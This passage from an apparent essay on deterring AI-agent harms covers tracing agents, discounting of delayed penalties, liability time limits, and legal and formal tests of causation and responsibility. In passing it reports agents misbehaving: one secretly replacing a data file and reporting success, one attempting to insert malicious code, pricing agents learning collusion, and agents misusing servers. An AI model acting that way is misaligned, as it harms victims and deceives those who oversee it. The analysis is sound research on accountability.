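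The host must keep logs that connect each input to a time, a session and an account, and must be willing to search them. The authority must reach the agent while it is still reading new material. An agent that ended months ago can't read a marker, but if the host still has the logs, it could search them for an unusual passage that the victim knows the agent read. The method also fails if operators run models on their own computers. Chocron and colleagues defend this limit by pointing out that even serious attackers use hosted models. One group, which they describe as suspected of Chinese state sponsorship, used Anthropic's Claude Code to run an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets. More attackers might switch to their own computers if hosts began to trace them reliably.

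### Finding the agent at fault within a team

Once investigators have the right account, they may find several agents behind it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models could identify which agent caused a failure and at what step. They collected logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, and human annotators marked the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, while the best method for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

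Naming the right agent about half the time could still support some deterrence. In a team of four agents where wrong guesses fall evenly on the three innocent ones, an agent that causes a failure has a 0.535 chance of being blamed. If it behaves and another agent causes the failure, its chance of being blamed is 0.155. The difference is 0.38, so a penalty of about 2.6 times the gain from misbehaving would be enough to deter it. The low score for finding the step is more troubling, because without the step investigators can't tell whether the agent made its own mistake or followed another's instructions.

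This kind of analysis needs a full record of what each agent wrote and did, which usually only the operator has. It also starts from a failed task, but an agent that breaks into another company's servers to finish its work may succeed at its task, leaving the operator no failure to investigate.

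## What if the harm appears years after the act?

Tracing an agent depends on logs, accounts and people who remember what happened, and all of these disappear with time. If a harm surfaces ten years after the act, investigators may have little evidence left. Delay also makes even a certain penalty a weaker deterrent, because a company usually minds losing money in ten years less than losing it today.

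### Discounting and decaying evidence

Economists describe impatience with a discount factor, γ, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to a consequence one period later relative to the same consequence now. With γ at 0.9 a year, a loss of 100 next year counts as 90 today, and a loss of 100 in ten years counts as about 35. If the penalty arrives T years after the act, Becker's condition becomes p × γ^T × s > b, so the penalty that stops the act must exceed

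b/(p × γ^T).

At p = 0.04, an immediate penalty must be more than 25 times the gain to deter the act. A ten-year delay raises this to about 72 times. For the operator who gained 100,000 by secretly using other firms' servers, the threshold rises from 2,500,000 to about 7,200,000.

This calculation holds p at 0.04, but p also falls over time. Hosts delete logs, employees leave, and developers retire models, after which nobody can rerun them. Suppose that each year investigators lose 10% of the cases they could still have traced and proved. Then p after T years is 0.04 × 0.9^T, which is about 0.014 after ten years.

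| Delay | Penalty as a multiple of the gain, discounting only | With evidence also decaying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 |
| 1 year | 28 | 31 |
| 5 years | 42 | 72 |
| 10 years | 72 | 206 |
| 20 years | 206 | 1,691 |

With these numbers, the loss of evidence has the same effect as doubling the delay. The required penalty soon exceeds what anyone can pay. For an operator with 2,000,000 to lose, the largest possible penalty outweighs a gain of up to 80,000 if imposed immediately, but only up to about 9,700 if imposed after ten years.

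Discounting matters less for a penalty of h/p, which is meant to make the agent bear the harm, because the harm may also lie in the future. If society discounts a harm ten years away at the same rate as the agent discounts the penalty, the two discounts cancel out. If society's yearly γ is 0.98 and the agent's is 0.9, the penalty must be about 2.3 times h/p. But the harm should be discounted only if it occurs late. Victims who suffer from the start and learn the cause late have no reason to accept a discount.

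Delay also creates an incentive to conceal harm. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026), a theoretical paper on delayed rewards in biology, economics and machine learning, shows that postponing a loss is beneficial as long as the loss grows more slowly than discounting shrinks it. In the example, each extra year of concealment cuts the expected penalty by 19% through discounting and lost evidence. The penalty would have to grow by about 23% a year to offset this, far more than courts usually add in interest.

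### Which harms stay hidden?

Latent harm is harm that exists or is under way long before anyone can observe it. In some incidents of 2026, months passed between an agent's act and its discovery. Language-model agents are too new for anyone to have documented a ten-year gap, so the cases that worry people most are partly hypothetical.

The closest to a documented case of delayed harm is a flaw left in software. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and failed only because the maintainer rejected it. An agent could also leave a weakness by accident, which would cause no harm until an attacker found it. No source discussed here records such a flaw surfacing years later.

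Researchers have seen an agent corrupt a dataset only in simulation, when Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a data file and reported a routine success. In a real case, an agent could fill gaps in medical records with plausible values, and doctors might use diagnostic software trained on those records for years before anyone noticed the errors.

Slow changes in a market are the hardest to detect, because customers don't know what prices would otherwise have been. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests for language models, adapts an earlier experiment that measured how much GPT-4 pricing agents collude in a simulated market. The case where such agents gradually raise prices across a real market, by too little each month to attract attention, is still hypothetical.

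### How patient are AI agents?

The example assumes a discount factor of 0.9. The same symbol, γ, means something else in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it. There, γ sets how much a reward counts at each later step, and Tannira and Bettencourt note that the field mostly treats it as a setting chosen for computational convenience. With γ at 0.99 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its value, even if those steps take only an hour. But this γ governs how training credits early acts for later rewards, and the trained model does not necessarily discount next year's money in the same way.

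*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), an experiment on supply-chain bargaining, makes a similar distinction. The researchers set the discount factor that agents apply between rounds of offers in the prompt, and kept it separate from the principal's discounting over real time, because a round between agents takes seconds while the surrounding business process waits for human review and approval. How much a future fine deters the operator depends on the operator's discounting over real time, unless the agent makes the decision and applies a different rate.

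*EconEvals* measured that rate. It asked 16 models to choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. Their choices implied annual interest rates from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or a γ between about 0.96 and 0.89. The 0.9 in the example is near the impatient end of that range. At GPT-5 mini's rate, the multiple after ten years would be under 40 instead of 72. Newer models tended to answer more consistently, and adding a user's name to the question barely changed the implied rate.

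Other measurements differ from the *EconEvals* figures. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found that language models discount the future three to eight times less steeply than people do. People discount very steeply when answering such questionnaires, so the models' discounting is still substantial. In the usual formula, a reward D days away keeps 1/(1 + kD) of its value, and k is about 0.013 for people. With a third to an eighth of that k, a reward a year away keeps only 39% to 63% of its value, compared with 89% to 96% on the *EconEvals* figures. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found no consistent pattern of discounting in most of the models it tested, which included small ones such as Qwen3-4B. Larger models may be more consistent.

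The models may also be imitating human answers. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reports a model's explanation that it had no use for money and had estimated its answer from research on human impatience. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, but if this one is accurate, the questionnaire measured the model's knowledge of people. All of these tests also offered rewards, not penalties. People often want to get a loss over with, as Tannira and Bettencourt point out, so a late penalty can bother them more than simple discounting predicts. Nobody seems to have checked whether this is also true of language models.

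A developer may also be able to change γ. Rios-Sialer and colleagues altered the internal activity of Qwen3-4B and raised the odds of it favouring long-term answers over short-term ones by a factor of about 3.4. The same method could also make it favour short-term answers, so a regulator can't treat an agent's patience as fixed.

### When nobody is left to penalise

An agent can discount a penalty heavily without being impatient. Tannira and Bettencourt consider the risk of not being there to collect a reward the most important source of discounting, and the same reasoning applies to a penalty. A perfectly patient operator with a 10% chance of closing each year gives a penalty ten years away a weight of 0.35, as in the example. A calculation that includes closure in both γ and the chance of collecting the penalty counts it twice.

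Many agents have practically no chance of still existing in ten years, so no penalty imposed then is large enough to deter them. The task may end within an hour, the developer may retire the model within a few years, and the operator may be a company set up for a single project. The person behind an agent may also be gone, as in soniafpearson's example of a creator who means to monitor an agent but then dies or disappears. Keeping the company in legal existence solves only part of the problem, since the model and instructions behind the decision may have changed completely by the time the company pays.

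More capable agents may be better at ignoring late penalties. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the first option could pay out in time. Qwen3-4B still chose the second about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose correctly at least 95% of the time. By the same logic, an agent whose objective ends in a year should ignore a fine in year ten, unless its instructions also tell it to count the operator's later losses.

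### What the law does about slow injuries

Courts have faced this problem with toxic substances. Asbestos can cause cancer decades after exposure, when the employer may have closed and the records may be gone. But a company also needs to know when its liability for old products ends, and any evidence that survives can mislead a court. European product liability law tries to balance these interests with two time limits, one starting when the victim learns of the harm and the other when the product goes on the market.

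Mason Hayes & Curran's *Application of limitation periods under the PLD* (2026) describes how the EU's Court of Justice applied the time limits on product liability claims in *LF v Sanofi Pasteur*. A woman received a vaccine in 2003, developed symptoms from 2004 and learned in 2008 that she had a rare muscle disorder, which she attributed to aluminium in the vaccine. The court held that a victim's three years to sue begin once the damage is definitely apparent and can be linked to the product, even if the illness is still getting worse. It also upheld an absolute limit of ten years after the product goes into circulation, reasoning that people with progressive illnesses can ordinarily sue within that time. It treated injuries that stay unknowable for many years as a different problem.

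The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, addresses that problem in part. It makes manufacturers liable for defective software as well as physical goods, and sets three limits:

- Victims have three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable.
- The right to compensation ends ten years after the product went on the market, unless the victim has already sued.
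- The ten years become 25 if the victim couldn't sue in time because a personal injury was latent.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the EU corrected in May. Older products stay under the previous directive, which has no 25-year exception. Member states have been slow to adopt national laws implementing the new directive. Hungary was the only one to have done so by June 2026, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December.

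The three-year limit suits harms by AI agents fairly well, because it doesn't start until the victim should know whom to sue. The 25-year exception helps much less, because its wording covers latent injuries but not latent defects. Suppose an agent writes faulty code for an insulin pump, and after twelve years the fault causes a sudden overdose. The defect was hidden, but the injury was immediate, so the ten-year limit appears to apply. The ten-year period restarts if somebody substantially modifies the pump. A software update that creates a new hazard could restart it, but not every update does.

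Many other latent harms fall outside the Directive. Only natural persons can claim, and not for property or data that they use for professional purposes, so the Directive wouldn't cover the firms in the server example. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. Victims can still bring claims based on fault under national law. But for a claim that rests on the Directive alone, p falls to zero once the cut-off passes.

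### Charging before the harm appears

A regulator could avoid the delay by charging for a risk when the agent creates it, as in Polinsky and Shavell's example of the substandard chemical tank. If a careless software change has a 2% chance of doing 1,000,000 of damage within ten years, the operator would pay 20,000 now. The agent's impatience no longer matters, and the records are still fresh. But someone has to estimate the chance and the damage in advance. If the true chance is 0.02%, the right charge is 200, and charging 20,000 would stop a lot of useful work.

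Even if the regulator waits for the harm to appear before charging for it, the developer must guess in advance what it will have to pay. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer who is more optimistic about the risks than society is and whose beliefs the regulator can't observe. If the regulator charges for actual damage afterwards, the developer expects a small bill and takes too much risk. Charging for expected damage in advance can correct the decision to release the system widely, but the developer may experiment too much before release. It overvalues experiments because it expects the results to move society towards its own optimistic view.

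Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer staged approval. The regulator either allows release or first requires a test on a set number of users, after which it permits full release or withdraws the system. This achieves the best outcome in their model, but the model is poorly suited to latent harm because it assumes that the chance of learning something from a test depends on how many people take part, not on how long the test lasts. A test on a million users for six months could still miss a fault that takes ten years to appear.

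A bond deals with operators who disappear. The operator deposits money when it starts using the agent and gets it back, with interest, if no harm has come to light after an agreed period. This makes collection certain, which raises p in the server example from 0.04 to 0.05 if the evidence survives. But the operator still loses the money only in the future. Suppose the deposit earns 3% a year for ten years and the operator's γ is 0.9. The deposit must then exceed about 4,300,000 to outweigh the gain of 100,000. Because the interest doesn't make up for the operator's discounting, tying up that sum costs it the equivalent of about 2,300,000 today, even if it does nothing wrong.

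Better monitoring would make the bond affordable. If an inspection before the deposit is returned raised p to 0.5, the deposit would fall to about 430,000 and its cost to an honest operator to about 230,000. The bond's designer must still choose the amount and the period in advance, and a bond returned in year ten is no use against a fault that surfaces in year eleven. As soniafpearson notes, an agent without a human backer would also have to earn the deposit outside the legal system before it could register.

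Insurance turns a possible penalty in the distant future into a premium that the operator pays every year. It can deter careless conduct if the insurer checks how the operator runs its agents and charges more for dangerous practices. But the insurer bases the premium on the claims it expects to pay, not on all the harm the agent does. If the 1,000,000 of damage in the server example stayed hidden for ten years and p fell to 0.014, expected compensation would be only about 14,000, which the operator would willingly pay to gain 100,000. Insurance therefore doesn't strengthen a weak legal threat, and a cut-off on claims lowers the premium further.

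### Weil's proposal: learning from smaller cases

Some harms would be too large for anyone to pay for, whenever they appeared. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes of this kind, which existing liability law can't deter. He proposes to bring the expected liability forward through punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. Courts would award them against the people responsible for an AI system, rather than the agent itself, when the system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have been much worse. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes the idea as requiring a smaller harm that the company can pay for without going bankrupt, because a judgment after a catastrophe would be unenforceable.

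Suppose a developer's agents have a 0.1% chance each year of causing 100 billion in damage, and a 10% chance of a near miss that does 1 million. The catastrophe's expected damage is 100 million a year. To make the developer bear that cost through near misses alone, a court would have to add 1 billion to the 1 million in compensation each time, or 2 billion if courts traced only half of the near misses. The penalty may then be more than the developer can pay, which is the problem Weil set out to solve. He would combine punitive damages with strict liability and, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

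The main objection is again that the damages depend on an uncertain estimate. In this example, a jury that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% instead of 0.1% multiplies the damages by ten, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check its figure against. Companies might also work hard to prevent embarrassing small incidents without reducing the larger danger. Weil replies, in a passage quoted in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that the damages should depend heavily on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one. This principle is sensible, but the court would have to estimate that effect too.

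Weil accepts that his scheme can deter only large incidents that are associated with smaller, more likely ones. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* describes a troubling case without those smaller incidents, in which a system serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. A hidden fault that causes no trouble for ten years can give just as little warning.

The proposal may suit ordinary latent harms better than catastrophes. Suppose an agent has made similar changes to software at 1,000 companies, and one company's software is found to have a serious flaw in the first year. Engineers could examine a sample from the other 999. If 5% of the sample had the same flaw, the court could base its award on about 50 further flaws while the operator still existed and the logs were intact. The court would still have to estimate how many of those flaws would cause damage, but it would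 have evidence to start from.

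## Who caused the harm when several agents produced it together?

When several agents act harmfully and the result would have been the same if any one of them had not acted, investigators may be unable to name the cause, even if they notice the harm at once and have complete logs of what every agent did. Courts ordinarily ask whether the injury would have occurred but for the defendant's act, which Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, calls perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. This test works well when one agent is at fault, but it can clear every agent when several are.

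### Three ways to crash a booking service

Suppose a clinic's booking service crashes whenever it receives 60 or more requests in one second, and a crash costs the clinic 60,000. AI agents seeking appointments for their users could crash it in three ways:

- Two at once: agents A and B each send 60 requests in the same second.
- One before the other: A sends 60 requests at 9:00 and crashes the service. B sends 60 at 9:01, when the service is already down.
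- A crowd: a hundred agents send one request each in the same second.

No agent is a but-for cause of the crash in any of these cases. When A and B act at once, either batch would have crashed the service on its own. When A acts first, B's batch would have crashed it a minute later anyway. In the crowd, the other 99 requests would still have crashed it if any one agent had held back.

If a regulator charges each agent only for the difference it made, neither pays anything, although the clinic has lost 60,000. This rule can still deter A if A expects B to hold back, because A's batch would then cause the whole loss. But if each expects the other to go ahead, both can send their batches without paying a penalty.

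Charging every agent the full harm collects 120,000 from A and B and 6,000,000 from the crowd. It also discourages harmless use. Suppose an agent's single request is worth 100 to its user, and there is a one-in-twenty chance that at least 60 other requests will arrive in the same second. If tracing is certain, the agent faces an expected charge of 3,000 for a crash its request would not help cause. A low chance of being traced reduces the overcharge. If each agent in the crowd had only a 1% chance of paying, the clinic would receive 60,000 on average.

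The but-for test fails less often if the penalty falls on operators. If one operator runs all hundred agents, the service would not have crashed without that operator's conduct. Similarly, most of the 700 agents in the July attack on Hugging Face could probably have stayed out without changing the outcome, but the attack would not have happened without OpenAI's test. Cases are harder when the agents belong to different operators, or when the penalty is meant to reach the agents themselves.

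### Wright's test: a necessary element of a sufficient set

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a different test in 1985, building on work by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, usually called NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set), an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of one set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, argue that the but-for test demands too much because it requires the act to have been necessary given everything else that happened.

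To apply the test, investigators list the things that actually happened and look for a group of them that was enough to cause the crash. They then remove the agent's act from the group. If what remains is no longer enough, the act was a cause.

When A and B act at once, A's batch is enough by itself to cause the harm. A group containing only that batch would be empty without it, so A is a cause. The same reasoning applies to B. In the crowd, any 60 requests are enough, but 59 are not. Each of the hundred agents belongs to some group of 60 that would not be enough without its request, so all hundred are causes.

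The case where A acts first is harder because B's 60 requests also look like a sufficient set, which would make B a cause of a crash that happened before B acted. Wright discusses a woman who drinks poisoned tea and is shot dead before the poison takes effect. He argues that the poison would be a cause only if she had been alive when it took effect. Likewise, B's requests could crash the service only if it was running when they arrived, and it wasn't.

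In his 2008 paper, Halpern objects that this answer relies on an idea of sufficiency that Wright never defines. If a woman drinks deadly tea, she will die whether or not somebody shoots her first, so the tea seems sufficient for her death. He also asks where the list of conditions should stop, and whether it should include her lack of immunity to the poison or the fact that nobody gave her an antidote.

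Halpern fixes this by requiring strong sufficiency, which means the set must remain sufficient when anything else that actually happened is added to it. B's batch fails this test because it is no longer enough to cause a crash once we add the fact that it never reached a running service. A's batch passes, so A alone is the cause.

Another objection is that NESS counts too many agents as causes. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, criticises a similar idea in the Third Restatement, an influential summary of American injury law. He warns that courts could hold a defendant liable for conduct that was neither a but-for cause of the harm nor sufficient to produce it. Each request in the crowd fits this description. But if that excuses each agent, it excuses all hundred, and the clinic has no claim against anyone. The objection is more persuasive as a reason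 to limit what each agent pays than to excuse them all.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition: changing one fact while holding others fixed

Computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for question but changed the circumstances in which investigators ask it. They describe a situation with variables, such as whether A sends its batch and whether the service crashes, and equations that show how each variable depends on the others. An act, or a group of acts, is a cause if it meets three conditions:

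1. The act and the harm both happened.
2. With certain other facts held fixed, changing the act would have prevented the harm.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a lit cigarette can cause a fire, but dropping it and sneezing is not a cause.

Most of the disputes concern which facts investigators may hold fixed. Early versions of the definition let them suppose, within limits, things that didn't happen. For example, they could suppose that B had sent nothing and then ask whether A made a difference. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) lets them hold fixed only facts that were actually true.

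He made the change partly because the early versions could give strange results. If a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, those versions count the 17 supporters as causes of the victory, but not the two opponents. If a third candidate also runs and gets no votes, the two opponents count as causes too.

The 2015 version handles the case in which A acts first. B's batch never reached a running service. If investigators hold that fact fixed and remove A's batch, the service doesn't crash, so A is a cause. B is not a cause, because no fact they could hold fixed would make the crash depend on B's batch.

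When A and B act at once, investigators would have to change both batches to prevent the crash, so the two batches together are the cause and each is only part of it. In the crowd example, they would have to remove 41 requests to get down to 59, so any 41 agents together form a cause and every agent is part of one.

| Test | A and B at once | A before B | Crowd of a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for, one agent at a time | Neither | Neither | None |
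| NESS, with strong sufficiency | Both | A | All |
| Early Halpern–Pearl versions | Both | A | All |
| Halpern's 2015 version | The two together | A | Any 41 together |

Whether an agent is a cause or only part of one matters little for penalties if the law holds the agent liable either way. The tests disagree more seriously when contributions are unequal. Halpern imagines that company A dumps 100 kilograms of waste in a river and company B dumps 60. If 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish, A is the only cause under the 2015 version, because B's waste made no difference with or without A's. Under the early versions, B's status depends on whether A could have dumped between 21 and 79 kilograms. A supporter of NESS could count B as a cause by considering only part of A's waste, since B's 60 kilograms plus 20 of A's are enough to kill the fish, and the 20 alone are not.

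Halpern notes that B should typically count as a contributor for legal purposes. Deterrence is another reason to count B. If small contributors escape penalties whenever there is a larger one, an operator can avoid penalties by letting its agents overload only services that someone else is already overloading more heavily.

### The choice of model, and agents that react to one another

Under the Halpern–Pearl approach, an act is a cause only relative to a particular model of the situation. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, accept that two closely related models can lead to opposite conclusions. If the model of the simultaneous crash includes a variable for whether B's batch hit the service alone, investigators can hold fixed the fact that it didn't. Removing A's batch then prevents the crash, so A becomes the only cause and B isn't even part of one. Halpern regards this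 kind of sensitivity as a strength, because the choice of variables shows what people care about. In a lawsuit, however, each operator would propose a model in which the other's agent was the only cause.

Failures to act raise a related problem. Halpern describes a sick patient whom none of a hospital's 100 doctors treats, although only one was assigned to him. Any of them could have treated him, so without further restrictions all 100 are causes of his continuing illness. Halpern's solution is to compare what happened only with situations that are at least as normal, and doctors don't normally treat other doctors' patients. A company with 100 monitoring agents could use the same reasoning to single out the one assigned to the system that failed, but only if it had clearly assigned one. Wright's *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001) treats overdetermined omissions as conceptually the hardest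 cases. An example would be a monitor that raises no alarm when the engineer on duty would have ignored it anyway.

Agents also watch and respond to one another. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) describes a bodyguard who puts an antidote in either the victim's water or his wine, and an assassin who sees which one the bodyguard chose and poisons the other. If the bodyguard chooses the water, Halpern's 2015 definition of causation counts that choice as a cause of the death, because an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead. By the same reasoning, a security agent that protected one server would be a cause of an attack on another.

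Triantafyllou and colleagues propose counting an act as a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined situation as in reality. They also exclude causes that rely on more changes than necessary. The bodyguard is then no longer a cause. The researchers tested the definitions on a simple card game in which the players take 12 actions in total, and the definitions often disagreed. Most games had at least 13 causes under the 2015 version, and in most games four or more of these broke the rule against unnecessary changes.

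The method of Triantafyllou and colleagues assumes that investigators know the complete causal model, including the random influences on each agent's choices. Language-model agents often choose partly at random, and the researchers point out that causal models which fit the same observed behaviour can imply different things about what would have happened otherwise. Investigators could estimate the probability that an agent would attack by restarting it many times from the same saved point and counting how often it did. They could not do this with a human suspect, but it requires the operator to have saved the agent's exact state.

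### What courts do when they can't tell who did it

Judges have often dealt with harms that several careless parties might have caused. In the four leading cases below, evidence is missing, whereas in the booking example everybody knows what happened. The judges in these cases relaxed the requirement that the victim trace the harm to one defendant, which raises the probability of sanction, p, at the step where it is often lowest.

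In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men hunting quail in California fired towards their companion at the same time, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court held each man liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that his shot hadn't caused it.

The *Summers* rule fits a case in which logs narrow the search to two operators, both of them careless. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains that an operator can be careless in choosing an agent or in supervising it, so the carelessness condition is not hard to meet. The rule also gives operators a reason to keep their logs, because deleting them destroys evidence the operators need for their own defence. Without the rule, an operator normally benefits from deleting its logs, because the victim then can't prove their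 case.

Penalising the hunter who missed doesn't weaken deterrence the way penalising the innocent usually does, because he was careless too and could have avoided the penalty by not firing. This doesn't hold if the suspects include careful operators. The rule also depends on having all the possible culprits in court, which is unrealistic if some of the agents were anonymous or ran on private computers.

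The plaintiff in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell, developed tumours that she attributed to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't identify the one that had supplied her mother. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it couldn't have made the pills her mother took.

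Market share was a reasonable stand-in for risk because the companies sold essentially the same drug. AI agents differ far more from one another. Suppose two developers' coding agents sometimes write the same security flaw, and nobody recorded which agent wrote which program. The first developer has 40% of the market, and its agent writes the flaw once in 10,000 programs. The second has 60%, and its agent writes it once in 1,000. If damages were divided by market share, the first developer would pay 40% of them, even though its agent wrote only about 6% of the flaws.

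The incentive to improve is also weak. If the first developer halves its error rate, it saves only 40% of the damage it prevents, and the rest of the savings go to its competitor. Market share would work better for copies of one model that several companies resell unchanged, although a copy's instructions and permissions can still change the risk.

In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Medical science couldn't show which exposure was responsible, so the workers couldn't prove that any one employer was a but-for cause. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk, and that the workers could recover in full from any employer that had done so.

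Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, the Lords limited each employer's liability to the share of the risk it had created. One of the victims had also exposed himself to asbestos while self-employed. Parliament removed this limit for mesothelioma within months, so a victim could again recover full damages from one solvent employer.

The difference between the two rulings matters for agents whose operators tend to dissolve. Suppose three careless operators contribute equally to the risk of a harm of 900,000, and two have dissolved by the time it appears. The third pays 300,000 under *Barker*, with the victim bearing the rest, and the full 900,000 under *Fairchild*. *Barker* is better for deterring the surviving operator because it limits liability to that operator's own contribution, but *Fairchild* gives the operator a reason not to let its agents work alongside those of operators that may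 soon dissolve. Neither ruling deters operators that expect to dissolve before the harm appears.

The conditions of *Fairchild* are harder to meet for AI agents than they may seem. In that case, the employers had all created the same kind of risk by the same mechanism, and scientists could not separate their contributions. Two agents working on one database might create different kinds of risk. But if the models and their instructions are preserved, engineers can rerun them and estimate how often each produces the fault. A court could then divide liability by share of the risk, as in *Barker*, instead of falling back on market share, as the court did in *Sindell*.

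### When prices rise without an agreement

Pricing software is the best-studied example of several agents harming outsiders together. Campedelli (2025) notes in *A Criminology of Machines* that algorithmic price collusion has already caused scandals in real markets. In a well-known American case from 2015, people who sold posters on Amazon had agreed on prices themselves and used software to carry out the agreement, so prosecutors could treat it as an ordinary conspiracy. Software that arrives at high prices by itself is a harder problem.

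*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market in which simple learning programs set prices for competing firms. The programs could see past prices but couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude. They learned by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of rounds. On a scale where 0% is the profit under normal competition and 100% is the profit of a monopoly, their profits typically reached 70% to 90%.

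High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The programs had learned to retaliate against price cuts, which is how human cartels stop their members from undercutting each other.

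These programs needed so much practice that they might never have learned to collude in a real market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 agents needed much less. They gave the agents the history of prices and sales in a similar market and asked them to pursue long-run profit. The agents reached prices well above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. When the instructions also mentioned that undercutting a rival usually increases sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. The agents' written plans expressed concern about starting a price war.

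The but-for test works here, unlike in the booking example. Suppose two agents charge 14 for something that would cost 10 under competition. If either had charged 10, most customers would have bought from it, avoiding most of the total extra cost. Each agent is therefore a but-for cause of much of the harm, and the public price history shows exactly what each one charged.

The difficulty is finding an act that the law forbids. American and European competition law prohibits agreements between competitors but generally leaves a firm free to choose a high price for itself. Reacting to a rival's price is also lawful. The harm comes from how the two agents' strategies interact. Campedelli classes this kind of collusion as deviant, meaning that it departs from the norms people expect agents to follow, even when it isn't clearly illegal.

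Tracing is nearly certain to succeed, but the probability of a penalty (p) is still close to zero because there is no offence to prove. Dividing responsibility by market share or share of risk doesn't help, because a court must first recognise a wrong. A law that banned high prices would require regulators to know the competitive price, and would also punish firms whose costs had risen.

Penalizing the pricing strategy itself is more promising. A regulator could copy the method of Calvano and colleagues by placing a firm's pricing agent in a simulated market, forcing a rival to cut its price, and checking whether the agent retaliates. It would then penalize the operator for deploying an agent that punishes rivals' discounts, whether or not the rivals' agents do the same. But matching a discount can look much like punishing it, at least at first, so the test would have to run long enough to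 show whether the agent returns to the high price and leads its rival back to it.

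## How can responsibility be divided among agents in numbers?

The causation tests count all hundred agents in the crowd that crashed the clinic's booking service as causes, or as parts of a cause, but don't settle how much each should pay. Charging every agent the full 60,000 would collect a hundred times the loss, while charging each only for the difference it made would collect nothing. Computer scientists have proposed formulas that give each agent a degree of responsibility between zero and full. Most of them wanted to capture judgements about responsibility, not to set penalties, so a formula that seems fair can still be poor at deterring harm.

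### How close was the agent to deciding the outcome?

In 2004, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed that an agent's degree of responsibility should be

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the agent's act decisive. If a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each supporter is already decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before one more vote mattered, so each has a degree of 1/6. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, note that Chockler and Halpern meant these degrees to be comparable from one situation to another.

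When agents A and B each send enough requests to crash the service, one would have to hold back for the other to be decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In the crowd of a hundred agents, where 60 requests are enough, 40 would have to hold back for any one of the rest to be decisive, so each has a degree of 1/41.

These degrees don't have to add up to 1. If a regulator charged each agent its degree times the clinic's loss, A and B would pay 60,000 between them, but the crowd would pay about 146,000. If exactly 60 agents had each sent a request, each would be decisive and would pay the full 60,000. One more participant would halve what each agent pays, so agents planning such an act would have a strong reason to recruit others.

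An agent may not know which of these situations it is in. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame separately, as the average degree of responsibility over the situations the agent thought possible, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, knowing only that one rifle holds a live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If A thinks there is an 80% chance that nobody else will overload the service and a 20% chance that B will, A's blame is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2, or 0.9, whatever B then does.

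### What did the agent believe, and what would holding back have cost?

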